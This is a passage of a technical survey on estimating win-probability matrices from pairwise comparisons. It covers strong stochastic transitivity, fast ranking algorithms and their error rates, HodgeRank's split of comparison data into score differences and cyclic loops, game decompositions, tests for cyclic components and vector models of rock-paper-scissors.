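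MST therefore places no further restriction on the n²/4 probabilities between the halves, and each has one result. Even if we know which options are in which half, the result for one pair doesn't help us estimate the probability for another. With one result, the lowest possible worst-case squared error for a probability between 1/2 and 1 is about 0.043. These probabilities and their mirror images fill half the matrix, so the average squared error over the whole matrix is at least 0.021 however large n is.

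SST would rule out almost all of these matrices. Options in the same half tie, so the original form of SST would require all the probabilities between the halves to be equal. Even the sorted form would require them to be in order.

Shah and colleagues' own proof alternates between odd- and even-numbered options instead of splitting them into halves, which leaves at least n²/8 entries free. Ties in this construction can violate even WST. Option 2 ties with option 3, and option 3 ties with option 1, so WST requires option 2 to beat option 1 at least half the time, but option 1 may be the clear favourite. Giving the lower-numbered option a tiny advantage in each tied pair repairs the proof.

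The result applies when there is one comparison per pair. If each pair is compared m times, the observed proportion of wins has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4m), whether or not any form of transitivity holds. MST and WST can still hold and be useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a ranking exists, but they don't let a statistician substitute comparisons of other pairs for repeated comparisons of the same pair.

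### Missing comparisons

Most real data sets don't include every pair. Suppose each pair is compared with probability p, independently of the others. Shah and colleagues show that if p is at least some constant divided by n, the minimax error under SST is at least of order 1/(pn) and at most of order log²(n)/(pn). For single-score models, the upper bound is of order 1/(pn) if p is at least of order log²(n)/n.

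The product pn is roughly the number of opponents each option meets. With 10,000 options and p = 0.01, each option meets about 100 others, so 1/(pn) is the same as for 100 options that have all met each other. The accuracy depends on the number of results per option, so adding options doesn't help if each has few results.

To account for missing pairs, the estimator enters 1/2 for each one, 1/2 + 1/(2p) for each win and 1/2 − 1/(2p) for each loss, then finds the closest SST matrix as before. With p = 0.1, a win counts as 5.5 and a loss as −4.5. The expected entry for each pair is exactly P(a,b), even though these values fall outside [0, 1], because the exaggerated wins and losses make up for the entries of 1/2.

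Under SST, the comparison matrix may be impossible to estimate accurately if the missing pairs aren't random. In a single-score model, a connected chain of comparisons is enough to determine all the scores, given enough data on each pair in the chain. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, show that this isn't enough under SST. Suppose 999 players have each played only a champion, who beats each of them 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the 999 have equal scores, so every match between them should be even. Under SST, the probability that one of them beats another could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and more matches against the champion won't narrow this range.

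Pananjady and colleagues prove that the worst-case error stays above a constant whenever a fixed share of the options have never been compared with one another, or when there are two large groups with no comparisons between them. Two leagues joined by a few matches have this problem, since the results within each league would look the same whichever league was stronger. These lower bounds hold even in the very small part of the SST class where every favourite wins with the same probability.

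Randomising who plays whom can solve the problem without changing the tournament format. If the organisers assign players to the two leagues at random, the leagues will be about equally strong, and a player's position in one league is a good guide to their position overall. For the case in which every favourite wins with the same probability, Pananjady and colleagues prove that the error falls at least as fast as 1/√n with random assignment, even if the leagues never play each other. For SST matrices in general, their proof uses two rounds with separate random assignments. Random assignment is not enough if the average player has only a few opponents, as in the format with the champion.

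### What the average conceals

An average over n² entries can be small while some entries are badly wrong. With 1,000 options and an average squared error of 0.001, the squared errors add up to 1,000, so every probability involving one option could be off by 0.7 even if all the other estimates were perfect. Mao and colleagues therefore also study a stricter measure, which is based on how much a wrong ranking changes each option's row and takes the largest change instead of the average.

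The probabilities between close rivals are especially hard to estimate. In the matrices used to prove the lower bound, the uncertain entries are exactly those between neighbours in the ranking, and the rest of the data do not help to estimate them. These are often the probabilities people most want to know, such as how often the best chatbot beats the second best. The average error could be tiny even if the estimate of this one probability were off by more than 0.2. A hundred further comparisons of that pair would reduce its typical error to 0.05 or less, without any assumption about transitivity.

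## How close fast algorithms come to the best possible accuracy

Least squares comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error under strong stochastic transitivity (SST), but nobody knows how to compute it quickly when there are many options. Here, "fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of options. Fast algorithms have become much more accurate since 2015, but their worst-case error is still larger than the minimax error of about 1/n.

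### Why least squares is hard to compute

Least squares is easy to compute when the ranking is known, because the permitted matrices then form a convex set. When the ranking is unknown, the permitted matrices are the whole SST class, which Pananjady and colleagues write as the union of n! such sets, one for each ranking.

The union itself is not convex. For example, a matrix in which the favourite always wins satisfies SST whether the items are ranked a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b. But in the average of these three matrices, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, which is Condorcet's cycle. An algorithm that moves in small steps can therefore end at the best matrix for the wrong ranking, with no sign that another ranking would fit better.

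### Singular value thresholding

Singular value thresholding is a fast method that does not need to find the ranking. It starts with the singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The strength of each pattern is called its singular value. Noise in the results spreads over all n patterns, with a strength of at most about √n in each. The method removes or shrinks the patterns weaker than this and adds up the rest.

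The method works because a few patterns are enough to approximate a sorted matrix. If we divide the ranked options into s equal groups and replace each option's row with its group's average row, the average squared error is at most 1/s, because the entries in each column fall by at most 1 from top to bottom. The new matrix has only s different rows, so s patterns can reproduce it. Noise adds about 1/n to the error for each pattern we keep. The total, 1/s + s/n, is smallest when s is √n, which gives an error of order 1/√n.

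According to Mao and colleagues, Sourav Chatterjee proved the first bound for this method in 2015, of order n^(−1/4). Shah and colleagues improved it to 1/√n and showed that the method can't do better in the worst case. The method does poorly when the table has sharp boundaries. For example, if every favourite wins 90% of the time, the sorted table jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the diagonal. Reproducing this jump takes many patterns, most of them weaker than the noise.

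### Sorting by wins, then smoothing

Another approach is to guess the ranking from the number of wins and then find the closest matrix sorted in that order. This second step is called isotonic regression. Suppose each pair of four options plays ten games, with these results:

| | against a | against b | against c | against d | total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 22 |
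| b | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 16 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7 |

The win totals give the order a, b, c, d. Under SST, a must do at least as well against c as against b, but the observed proportions are 0.60 and 0.70, so the best fit replaces both with 0.65. Since b ranks above c, it must also beat c at least half the time, so its 0.40 becomes 0.50. The other results already fit:

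| | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Although c won six of its ten games against b, the method ranks b higher because b did much better against d. Full least squares would choose the same order out of the 24 possible ones. With thousands of options, the two methods will usually disagree.

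Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier*, analyse methods of this kind in general. They use half of the results to estimate the ranking and the other half for the smoothing, so that the same noise doesn't affect both steps. The error is then at most a constant times the sum of two parts, the error from a wrong ranking and the error that would remain if the ranking were known. The second part is already close to 1/n, so improving the method only requires improving the ranking.

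Ranking by wins gives an average squared error of order 1/√n. The number of wins in n games has a standard deviation of up to √n/2, so win counts often reverse two options whose expected totals differ by less than about √n. Under SST, the better option does at least as well against every opponent, so the differences between the two options' rows of win probabilities add up to at most about √n. Each difference is at most 1, so the squared differences also add up to at most about √n. The total over n rows is at most about n√n, and dividing by the n² entries gives 1/√n. Ranking by wins therefore matches the error rate of singular value thresholding, and it runs in nearly linear time.

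### Two-dimensional sorting

Ranking by win counts wastes information, because the counts include many results that can't help to separate two given options. Suppose every pair among 10,000 options is compared once, and the better option wins each comparison with probability 0.9. If two options are 50 places apart in the true ranking, the better one wins 40 more comparisons on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 42, so win counts put the two in the wrong order about one time in six.

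The expected 40-win difference comes entirely from the game the two options play against each other and their games against the 49 options ranked between them. They do equally well against the other 9,949, so those results add only noise. We don't know which 49 options matter, but we can estimate this from the win counts. If we count only games against the 400 opponents with the most similar win counts, the expected difference is still about 40, but the standard deviation falls to about 8.5, so we are very unlikely to put the two options in the wrong order.

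Mao and colleagues turned this idea into a method called two-dimensional sorting:

- Count each option's wins, and group opponents with similar counts into blocks. Merge neighbouring blocks that are too small.
- For every two options, compare their total wins and their wins against each block. If any difference is too large to be noise, rank the option with more wins higher.
- Choose a ranking that agrees with these decisions, and smooth as before.

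Mao and colleagues prove that their method's error is at most of order (log(n)/n)^(3/4), with a running time of order n^2.5. For 10,000 options, the logarithm raises this expression from 0.001 to about 0.005. But in their simulations, the method had a clearly smaller error than win counting.

### Combining many rows

Two-dimensional sorting decides the order of two options from their own two rows. *Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) gives a method that also uses the other rows. Suppose that, in a group of 200 options, 100 do slightly better than the rest against the same 100 opponents. We don't know which options or opponents these are, and any two rows are too noisy to compare. But the same advantage appears in 100 rows at once, so it can be the strongest pattern in the group's part of the table, and a singular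 value decomposition can then find it.

*Optimal Permutation Estimation in Crowd-Sourcing problems* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2022) presents an algorithm that sorts the options from the top down. It divides them into those clearly above the median, those clearly below and those it can't yet place, then divides the upper and lower groups again. For each division, it finds blocks of opponents where the group's average record changes sharply and uses a singular value decomposition to decide how much weight each should get. The error is of order n^(−5/6), apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

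The analysis assumes that the number of results per pair grows slowly with n. In *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023), Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen reached n^(−5/6), up to logarithmic factors, with a different algorithm that needs only one result per pair. If each pair is compared with probability p, the rate becomes (pn)^(−5/6), so the accuracy again depends on the number of opponents per option.

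The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| method | rate | value for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| singular value thresholding, first bound | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| singular value thresholding, sharp bound | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| win counts and smoothing | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| two-dimensional sorting | n^(−3/4) | 0.001 |
| Liu and Moitra; Pilliat and colleagues | n^(−5/6) | 0.0005 |
| least squares, no fast algorithm known | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |

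The last two rates differ by a factor of n^(1/6), which is only about 5 for 10,000 options and 10 for a million. Constant and logarithmic factors could easily matter more in practice.

### Where fast methods already match the optimum

Shah and colleagues showed that fast methods achieve an error of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, on two parts of the SST class. One part consists of single-score models, such as Bradley–Terry, with bounded scores. Finding the maximum-likelihood scores for these models is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

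The other consists of matrices in which every favourite's probability exceeds 1/2 by at least a fixed margin, such as when every favourite wins at least 60% of the time. A ranking that puts an option far from its true place then contradicts many results, which makes a nearly correct ranking easier to find. In 2008, Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where every favourite wins with the same probability. Mao and colleagues note that its running time grows as a large power of n, but that a later algorithm for this case takes only about n² steps.

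Fast methods are also optimal for the simpler problem of deciding which probabilities lie above a given threshold. A bettor, for example, might want to separate the matches that the first player wins at least 60% of the time from those that player wins at most 50% of the time. Graf, Carpentier and Verzelen (2024), in *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems*, give a fast algorithm that misclassifies at most about n/h² entries, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. Here h is half the width of the zone in which errors don't count, or 0.05 in this example.

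If a matrix contains only a few different probabilities, a few thresholds are enough to tell them apart. Graf and colleagues use this to prove that fast methods can also estimate such a matrix at the optimal rate. A matrix that no fast method can estimate at the optimal rate must therefore contain differences of many sizes.

More data can also remove the gap. Mao and colleagues prove that two-dimensional sorting reaches the optimal rate once each pair has enough results. It is also optimal under their stricter, worst-row measure of ranking error.

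### The conjectured gap

Some statistical problems seem to have a range in which the data contain the answer but no fast algorithm can find it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this range "possible-but-hard". The best-known example is the planted clique problem. Suppose any two of a million people know each other with probability 1/2, except that the members of one hidden group all know each other. An exhaustive search could in principle find a hidden group of fewer than a hundred, but the known fast algorithms need a group on the order of a thousand.

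Several researchers conjectured a gap of this kind for SST, partly because of a result about adaptivity, which is how much a method's error falls on easier matrices. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright proved that if the planted clique problem is hard, no fast method can adapt better than a method based on win counts.

That result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the minimax rate depends only on the hardest matrices. In an example from Carpentier and Verzelen, a hidden group of experts does better than chance on a hidden set of questions, and everyone else guesses. For some sizes of the group and the set, there is good evidence that fast algorithms fail where an exhaustive search succeeds. But in the worst case over all sizes, a linear-time algorithm matches the best possible ranking error up to logarithmic factors, because the largest errors occur at sizes where an exhaustive search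 has no real advantage.

### Tables that are monotone in one direction

A similar conjecture, that fast algorithms cannot reach the optimal rate, turned out to be false. Suppose n experts answer n questions, and a better expert is at least as likely as a worse one to answer each question correctly. The questions need not follow any order. The optimal rate for estimating the table of these probabilities is n^(−2/3), while the best earlier fast method reached only n^(−1/2). The 2023 paper by Pilliat and colleagues gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

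The algorithm improves a partial ranking step by step. The answers of experts already ranked above and below a group give an upper and a lower limit for the group's probability of success on each question. If the limits are close together, everyone in the group is about equally good at that question, so the algorithm drops it. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the remaining questions to compare the experts in the group, and repeats the process.

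Every SST matrix fits this model if we treat the options as experts and their opponents as questions. The algorithm's ranking error is then of order n^(−5/6), which is the best possible when the columns follow no order. Under SST the columns are also in order, so a ranking error of about 1/n is statistically possible, but the algorithm doesn't use the column order.

The gap closes if we already know the order of the columns, as when we can sort a test's questions by difficulty. Liu and Moitra came very close to the 1/n rate for square tables of this kind, and the 2022 paper by Pilliat and colleagues extended the result to tables of any shape and to missing data. In a tournament, however, the columns are the same options we are trying to rank, so an algorithm has to use one imperfect order to improve another.

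In their December 2025 review, Carpentier and Verzelen still give n^(−5/6) as the best rate of any fast algorithm for SST. They call it "an important open problem" whether a fast algorithm can be optimal for closely related tables whose rows and columns have separate unknown orders. No later paper appears to have closed the gap for SST. There is also little evidence that it can't be closed, since the review's hardness results concern hidden groups, not the estimation of SST matrices.

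## Splitting comparison data into a ranking part and a cyclic part

To measure how badly a ranking fits the data, we can find the scores that fit best and measure what is left over. Knowing that strong stochastic transitivity (SST) fails doesn't tell us this. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduces HodgeRank, a method that splits any table of comparisons into score differences and a cyclic component. It uses a discrete version of the mathematics physicists use to separate the swirling part of a fluid's flow from the rest.

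### Comparisons as flows

We can represent the data as a graph, with a point for each option and an edge between any two options that someone has compared. Each edge has a number Y(a,b) that measures how strongly the data favour a over b. This number can be the log-odds, the average winning margin in points, or the difference P(a,b) − P(b,a). Swapping the options changes its sign, so we can picture it as a flow along the edge.

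If one score per option fully explains the comparisons, then Y(a,b) = s(a) − s(b) on every edge. Jiang and colleagues call this a gradient flow because the scores work like heights on a hill. The differences around any loop therefore sum to zero.

Suppose instead that the flow is 2 from a to b, 1 from b to c and 0 from c to a. The sum around the loop is 3, so no scores can fit. The best-fitting scores are 2/3 for a and −1/3 for both b and c:

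| | flow | score difference | remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b over c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c over a | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The remainder is a loop with a flow of 1 on each edge. Multiplying each edge's score difference by its remainder and summing gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the two parts are at right angles. Their squared flows therefore add up to the total squared flow of 5 units, of which 3 are cyclic.

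### The best-fitting scores

HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

sum over compared pairs of w(a,b) × (Y(a,b) − (s(a) − s(b)))²

where the weight w(a,b) is usually the number of times people compared a and b. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives one equation per option:

sum over b of w(a,b) × (s(a) − s(b)) = sum over b of w(a,b) × Y(a,b)

Each option's fitted margins must have the same total as its observed margins. The fitted totals equal a matrix called the graph Laplacian multiplied by the list of scores. Solving these n linear equations takes at most about n³ steps. If the comparisons connect all the options, the solution is unique once we require the scores to add up to zero.

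When all pairs have equal weight, the equation reduces to

s(a) = (1/n) × sum over b of Y(a,b)

so each score is the average of a row of the table. In the example, a's row is 0, 2, 0, which averages 2/3. Jiang and colleagues point out that if every voter ranks every option, these averages give the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. HodgeRank extends this rule to data with missing comparisons.

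Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda count sometimes does not. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences, and no fast algorithm for it is known. According to a theorem of Saari and Merlin that Jiang and colleagues cite, each of the two rules must rank the other's first choice above the other's last choice, but their rankings need not agree on anything else.

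### Triangles and missing comparisons

The curl of a triangle is the sum of the flow around it, Y(a,b) + Y(b,c) + Y(c,a). It is 3 in the example and zero for any gradient flow. Jiang and colleagues split the remainder into two parts, which are also at right angles to each other. The curl part consists of loops around triangles in which people have compared all three pairs. The harmonic part consists of longer loops that go around a gap in the data.

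For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 1, and nobody has compared a with c or b with d. Each option wins as much as it loses, so all four scores are zero. The comparison graph also has no triangles, so the whole flow is harmonic.

If someone then compares a with c and finds them evenly matched, this creates two triangles, each with a curl of 2, and the same loop of four is now entirely curl. The options have not changed, so the harmonic part depends heavily on which comparisons are missing. When none are missing, the harmonic part is always zero, because a flow with no curl on any triangle then adds up along every chain and so comes from scores, as log-odds do under Bradley–Terry.

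The sizes of the curl and harmonic parts don't show where in the ranking the loops are, so one has to examine individual triangles to find out. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part makes the order of close neighbours unreliable but the broad ranking trustworthy. For example, diners' preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but diners might still agree that the second group is better. This reading is doubtful because the corners of a triangle can be far apart in the ranking. If diners have compared all pairs among 100 foods, a loop between the best, the middle and the worst would also count entirely as curl.

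### A cyclic component without a cycle

The worked example is 60% cyclic but contains no cycle, because a and c are evenly matched. If c beat a by 0.1, there would be a cycle, and the cyclic share would be 64%. If a beat c by 0.1, there would be a clear ranking of a, b, c, and the cyclic share would still be 56%.

Even a matrix that satisfies SST can have a cyclic component, because "cyclic" here only means that the log-odds of a over b and of b over c don't sum to those of a over c. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. The row averages are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the fitted log-odds are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. This leaves a loop of 1/3 on each edge, which accounts for a ninth of the squared flow. If n options follow the same pattern, with every favourite winning 73% of the time, the cyclic share is (n−2)/(3n). This approaches one third as n grows,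 even though the ranking is consistent.

Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish inconsistency, where the flow around a triangle is not zero, from intransitivity, where the preferences themselves form a cycle. With three options and equal weights, the preferences can form a cycle only if more than a third of the squared flow is cyclic, and they must form one if more than two-thirds is. With more options, they can form a cycle even when the cyclic share is tiny. Suppose a, b and c each beat d with log-odds of 3, while a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with log-odds of 0.3. The cyclic share is 1%, because the large differences between d and the others make up almost all of the squared flow.

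### The choice of scale and weights

The size of the cyclic component also depends on the scale we use to measure preferences. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.95, so P(a,c) = 0.997. The log-odds have no cyclic component. But the differences P(a,b) − P(b,a), P(b,c) − P(c,b) and P(a,c) − P(c,a) are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.994, so on this scale 8% of the squared flow is cyclic. If the three probabilities are instead 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The first two sum to the third, so the differences have no cyclic component, but the log-odds do. When every favourite wins equally often, the flow is the same size on every edge, so changing the scale doesn't change the cyclic share.

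The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and c 80% of the time, and b beats c 99% of the time:

| | score from probability differences | score from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.26 | 1.40 |
| c | −0.53 | −1.99 |

Option a is the Condorcet winner, but the log-odds put b first because b beats c so often. This cannot happen when SST holds and all pairs have equal weight. The higher-ranked of two options then does at least as well against every opponent, so its row average is at least as high on any scale. Log-odds are also infinite if one option won every comparison with another, so one has to adjust such results first.

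The weights matter just as much. In the worked example, suppose people compared a with b ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, with the same average results. The scores become 1.10 for a, −0.76 for b and −0.33 for c, so c ranks above b even though b beat c. The fit follows the heavily weighted result closely and moves most of the discrepancy onto the other two edges. The cyclic share of the weighted squared flow falls from 60% to about 10%. Two studies of identical preferences could therefore report very different cyclic shares if they compared the pairs in different proportions.

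### Films, currencies and web links

Jiang and colleagues tried HodgeRank on film ratings from Netflix. They chose six films whose average ratings had risen or fallen over 74 months, which makes it misleading to compare overall averages. To reduce the effect of this drift, they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. Measuring each pair by the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other, they found a cyclic share of 0.30. With average differences in star ratings, it was 0.77. (They also report a share above 1 for a third measure, which is impossible under their definition, so these figures call for some caution.)

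Six films form 15 pairs, and the scores can account for only 5 independent differences, so pure noise with equal weights would have a cyclic share of about 10/15, or 0.67. A perfect ranking in which the higher-ranked film won equally often in every pair would have a cyclic share of 0.22. The figure of 0.30 is therefore compatible with a good ranking, while 0.77 gives little reason to trust the scores.

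Jiang and colleagues concluded that the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* was unreliable because the curl of two triangles was large relative to the difference between the films' scores. But that difference was only about 0.004, compared with 0.39 between the top and bottom films, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio even if the curl is small. A safer conclusion is that the two films were nearly tied.

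Exchange rates are at the opposite extreme. On 6 November 2007, one US dollar bought 0.6869 euros and one euro bought 0.6974 pounds. Multiplying these gives 0.4790 pounds per dollar, which is exactly the direct rate. Jiang and colleagues found no curl in the logarithms of the rates between seven currencies, so the scores, which are the logarithms of each currency's value, fit perfectly. Any curl would have let traders make money by exchanging currencies in a circle.

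The third test used web links between 107 British universities. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, ranks pages by how often a person who follows links at random would visit them. For each pair of sites, Jiang and colleagues compared the probability of moving from one to the other with the probability of moving back. The resulting HodgeRank scores disagreed with PageRank on 7.1% of pairs with one-step probabilities, but on only 0.3% with two-step probabilities. HodgeRank therefore approximated PageRank well, but it was no closer than PageRank to an official ranking of research quality.

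### Splitting a game

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) applies the same mathematics to games with any number of players. Each point is a list of every player's choice, and an edge joins two lists that differ in one player's choice. The flow along the edge is what that player gains by switching. In any triangle, one player switches between three choices, so the gains around it add up to zero and there is no curl. This leaves a gradient part, called the potential component, and a harmonic part. Payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect do not appear in the flow, and the paper puts them in a separate, nonstrategic component.

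Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 2 if the choices match, and the second gets nothing either way. The four combinations form a ring, with flows of 0, 2, 0 and 2 around it. The harmonic part is the average, 1 on each edge, which leaves −1, 1, −1 and 1 for the potential part. The original game is therefore the sum of a potential game, in which both players get 1 for a match, and a harmonic game, in which a match gives the first player 1 and the second −1.

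A game with no harmonic component, called a potential game, always has at least one pure equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Harmonic games almost never have one, but they are always in equilibrium when every player chooses each option equally often. Most games fall between these two types. If every payoff in a game is within ε of the corresponding payoff in some potential game, then no player in the original game can gain more than 2ε by switching alone from an equilibrium of the potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the split to define a measure called potentialness, which is zero exactly when a game is harmonic.

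Rock-paper-scissors is a harmonic game in this sense, but HodgeRank would classify it as pure curl. HodgeRank uses a graph with three points, one for each option, which form a triangle, while Candogan and colleagues use a graph with nine points, one for each pair of choices the two players can make.

### Counting circular triads

Noise almost always produces some cyclic component, even if the true probabilities come from a single-score model. The oldest test for this is from 1940, when Kendall and Smith proposed counting circular triads, sets of three options in which each beats one of the others. If every pair has one winner and option i has W(i) wins, then

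circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − sum over i of W(i) × (W(i) − 1)/2

The first term is the number of sets of three options. The second is the number of those sets that are not circular, because each of them has exactly one option that beats the other two. If five options have 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 wins, there are 10 − 6 = 4 circular triads.

This count is closely related to HodgeRank. Let the flow be 1 from each winner to each loser, and let C be the cyclic part of the squared flow. Then

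circular triads = (n/8) × (C − (n−1)(n−2)/6)

The amount subtracted from C is the cyclic component that a perfectly consistent ranking has on this scale. The Kendall–Smith count therefore measures only the part of C that comes from loops in the results. It also uses only the winner of each pair, so it ignores winning margins.

### Testing for a cyclic component

Jiang and colleagues called the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking but gave no rule for how large is too large. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn it into a formal test for numerical results such as points margins. Their main statistic is

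R = sum over compared pairs of (number of comparisons) × (average result − fitted score difference)²

If the score differences are correct and the noise is normal with variance σ², then R/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). With 30 options and no missing pairs, that is 435 − 29 = 406. The null hypothesis of this test is that the differences add up on the chosen scale, so unlike the tests of weak stochastic transitivity described earlier, it can reject even when the ranking is perfectly consistent.

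Singh and Davidov simulated 30 options with 10 comparisons per pair and two true loops that shared an edge. At the 5% level, the tests detected the loops this often:

| test | power |
|---|---|
| Kendall–Smith count of circular triads | 0.078 |
| count of triads with a significantly nonzero sum | 0.496 |
| R | 0.818 |

The Kendall–Smith test did barely better than chance. Thirty options form 4,060 triads, and if the options are evenly matched, noise alone makes about a quarter of them circular, so two real loops hardly change the number of circular triads. R does better because it uses the size of every discrepancy.

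A test can be even more powerful than R if one knows which loops to test for. In another simulation, with three loops half as strong, R had a power of 0.366, while a test aimed at exactly those loops had 0.709. But aiming at the wrong loops reduces power. With three full-strength loops, R had a power of 0.996, while a test aimed at ten other loops had only 0.348.

R works less well when some pairs have many more comparisons than others. Singh and Davidov simulated a single loop among three options that had been compared with each other 20 times, while most other pairs had only two or three comparisons. The power of R was only 0.107, because hundreds of poorly measured pairs added noise. When they included only pairs with at least 10 comparisons, the power rose to 0.678.

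No test of this kind can work if the comparisons form a tree, because a tree has no loops, so the scores fit perfectly. The loop of four described earlier has no triangles, but the remainder is 1 on every edge, so R would detect its cyclic component given enough comparisons. This contradicts Singh and Davidov's claim that their tests can detect a cyclic component only if it includes a triangle of compared pairs.

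### Many options and few comparisons

With many options, a few loops are hard to detect. R combines roughly n²/2 squared discrepancies, and noise makes their average fluctuate by an amount of order 1/n. To be detected, the cyclic component must raise the average by at least that much. Singh and Davidov conclude that the number of loops must grow in proportion to n, which is true if the loops are equally strong and share no edge. About √n loops can be enough if they run the same way along a shared edge, because they reinforce each other there.

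If each pair is compared only once, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a large remainder comes from a cyclic component or from noise. Singh and Davidov address this by naming a small group of suspect options in advance. They assume the other options have no cyclic component and use them to estimate the noise. If the discrepancies within the suspect group are larger than that noise, the test rejects the single-score model.

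This method works even if many pairs have no comparisons, as long as there are enough triangles within the suspect group. In simulations with six suspects among 30 to 200 options, the power was between 0.42 and 0.55 when half of all pairs had a comparison, and between 0.31 and 0.43 when a third did. However, the method requires knowing the suspects beforehand, and Singh and Davidov acknowledge that finding them may be as hard as detecting the cyclic component. They also note that their methods do not fully use the structure of win-loss data, for which they suggest comparing observed win rates with fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities.

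### Nine seasons of basketball

Singh and Davidov applied R to nine National Basketball Association seasons from 2015–16 to 2024–25, excluding the pandemic-disrupted season. They rejected the single-score model in every season, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.0002 in the other eight.

These results are strong evidence that one fixed score per team doesn't fit, but the reason may not be that some teams' styles help them beat particular opponents. The model has no term for home advantage or for changes in a team's strength during the season. If a team lost its best player in January, its results against earlier and later opponents would be inconsistent, which would look like a cyclic component. The p-values also don't measure how large the cyclic component is.

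If the cause were lasting differences in style, we would expect the same teams to be involved from year to year. Singh and Davidov removed teams until the observed win rates contained no circular triads, which meant removing 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24. A team removed in one season had a 51% chance of being removed in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Tests that used one season's removed teams as the suspects for the following season usually had a power of less than a third. Many of the circular triads were probably noise, since teams in this league meet only a few times per season.

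## Vector models that can represent cycles

Vector models give each option a few coordinates and compute the log-odds for any pair from them, so they can predict the outcome for two options that have never been compared. HodgeRank's cyclic component can't do this because it has a separate number for every pair. Bradley–Terry uses one coordinate per option, and two are enough to represent rock-paper-scissors.

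### How a table of log-odds splits into blocks

Let A be a table of log-odds for n options, and let z be any list of n numbers. Multiplying z by A gives a list at right angles to z, because the term for each pair (a,b) cancels the term for (b,a). The space of lists contains separate planes, and in each plane A turns every list by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by a fixed factor. If a list is at right angles to all these planes, A sends it to zero. Each plane has two dimensions, so the rank of A (its number of independent rows) is always even.

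Mathematicians call this the real Schur form, and Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, applied it to ratings of game-playing programs. Each plane gives one block of the table, with two coordinates x and y per option:

log-odds of a over b = sum over blocks of (x(a)y(b) − x(b)y(a))

A table for n options needs at most n/2 blocks, rounded down. Three options therefore need only one block, whether or not they form a cycle.

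With many options, it helps to keep only a few blocks. Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022) show in *Principal Trade-off Analysis* that keeping the r strongest blocks gives the smallest total squared error of any table with rank 2r. The method does for comparisons what principal component analysis does for ordinary data, which is to summarise them in a few dimensions.

### One block as points in a plane

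With a single block, each option is a point (x, y) in a plane. If every option has y = 1, the log-odds of a over b are x(a) − x(b), which is Bradley–Terry. In general, if r is a point's distance from the origin, then

log-odds of a over b = r(a) × r(b) × sin(angle from a to b, anticlockwise)

So a beats b if b is less than half a turn anticlockwise from a, and the advantage is largest at a quarter turn.

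For rock-paper-scissors, we can place three points 120 degrees apart on a circle whose squared radius is 2:

| | angle | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0° | 1.41 | 0 |
| scissors | 120° | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| paper | 240° | −0.71 | −1.22 |

The log-odds of rock over scissors are 2 × sin(120°), or about 1.73, so rock wins with a probability of about 0.85. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock with the same probability. A squared radius of 5.3 would raise these probabilities to 0.99, but no finite radius gives exactly 1.

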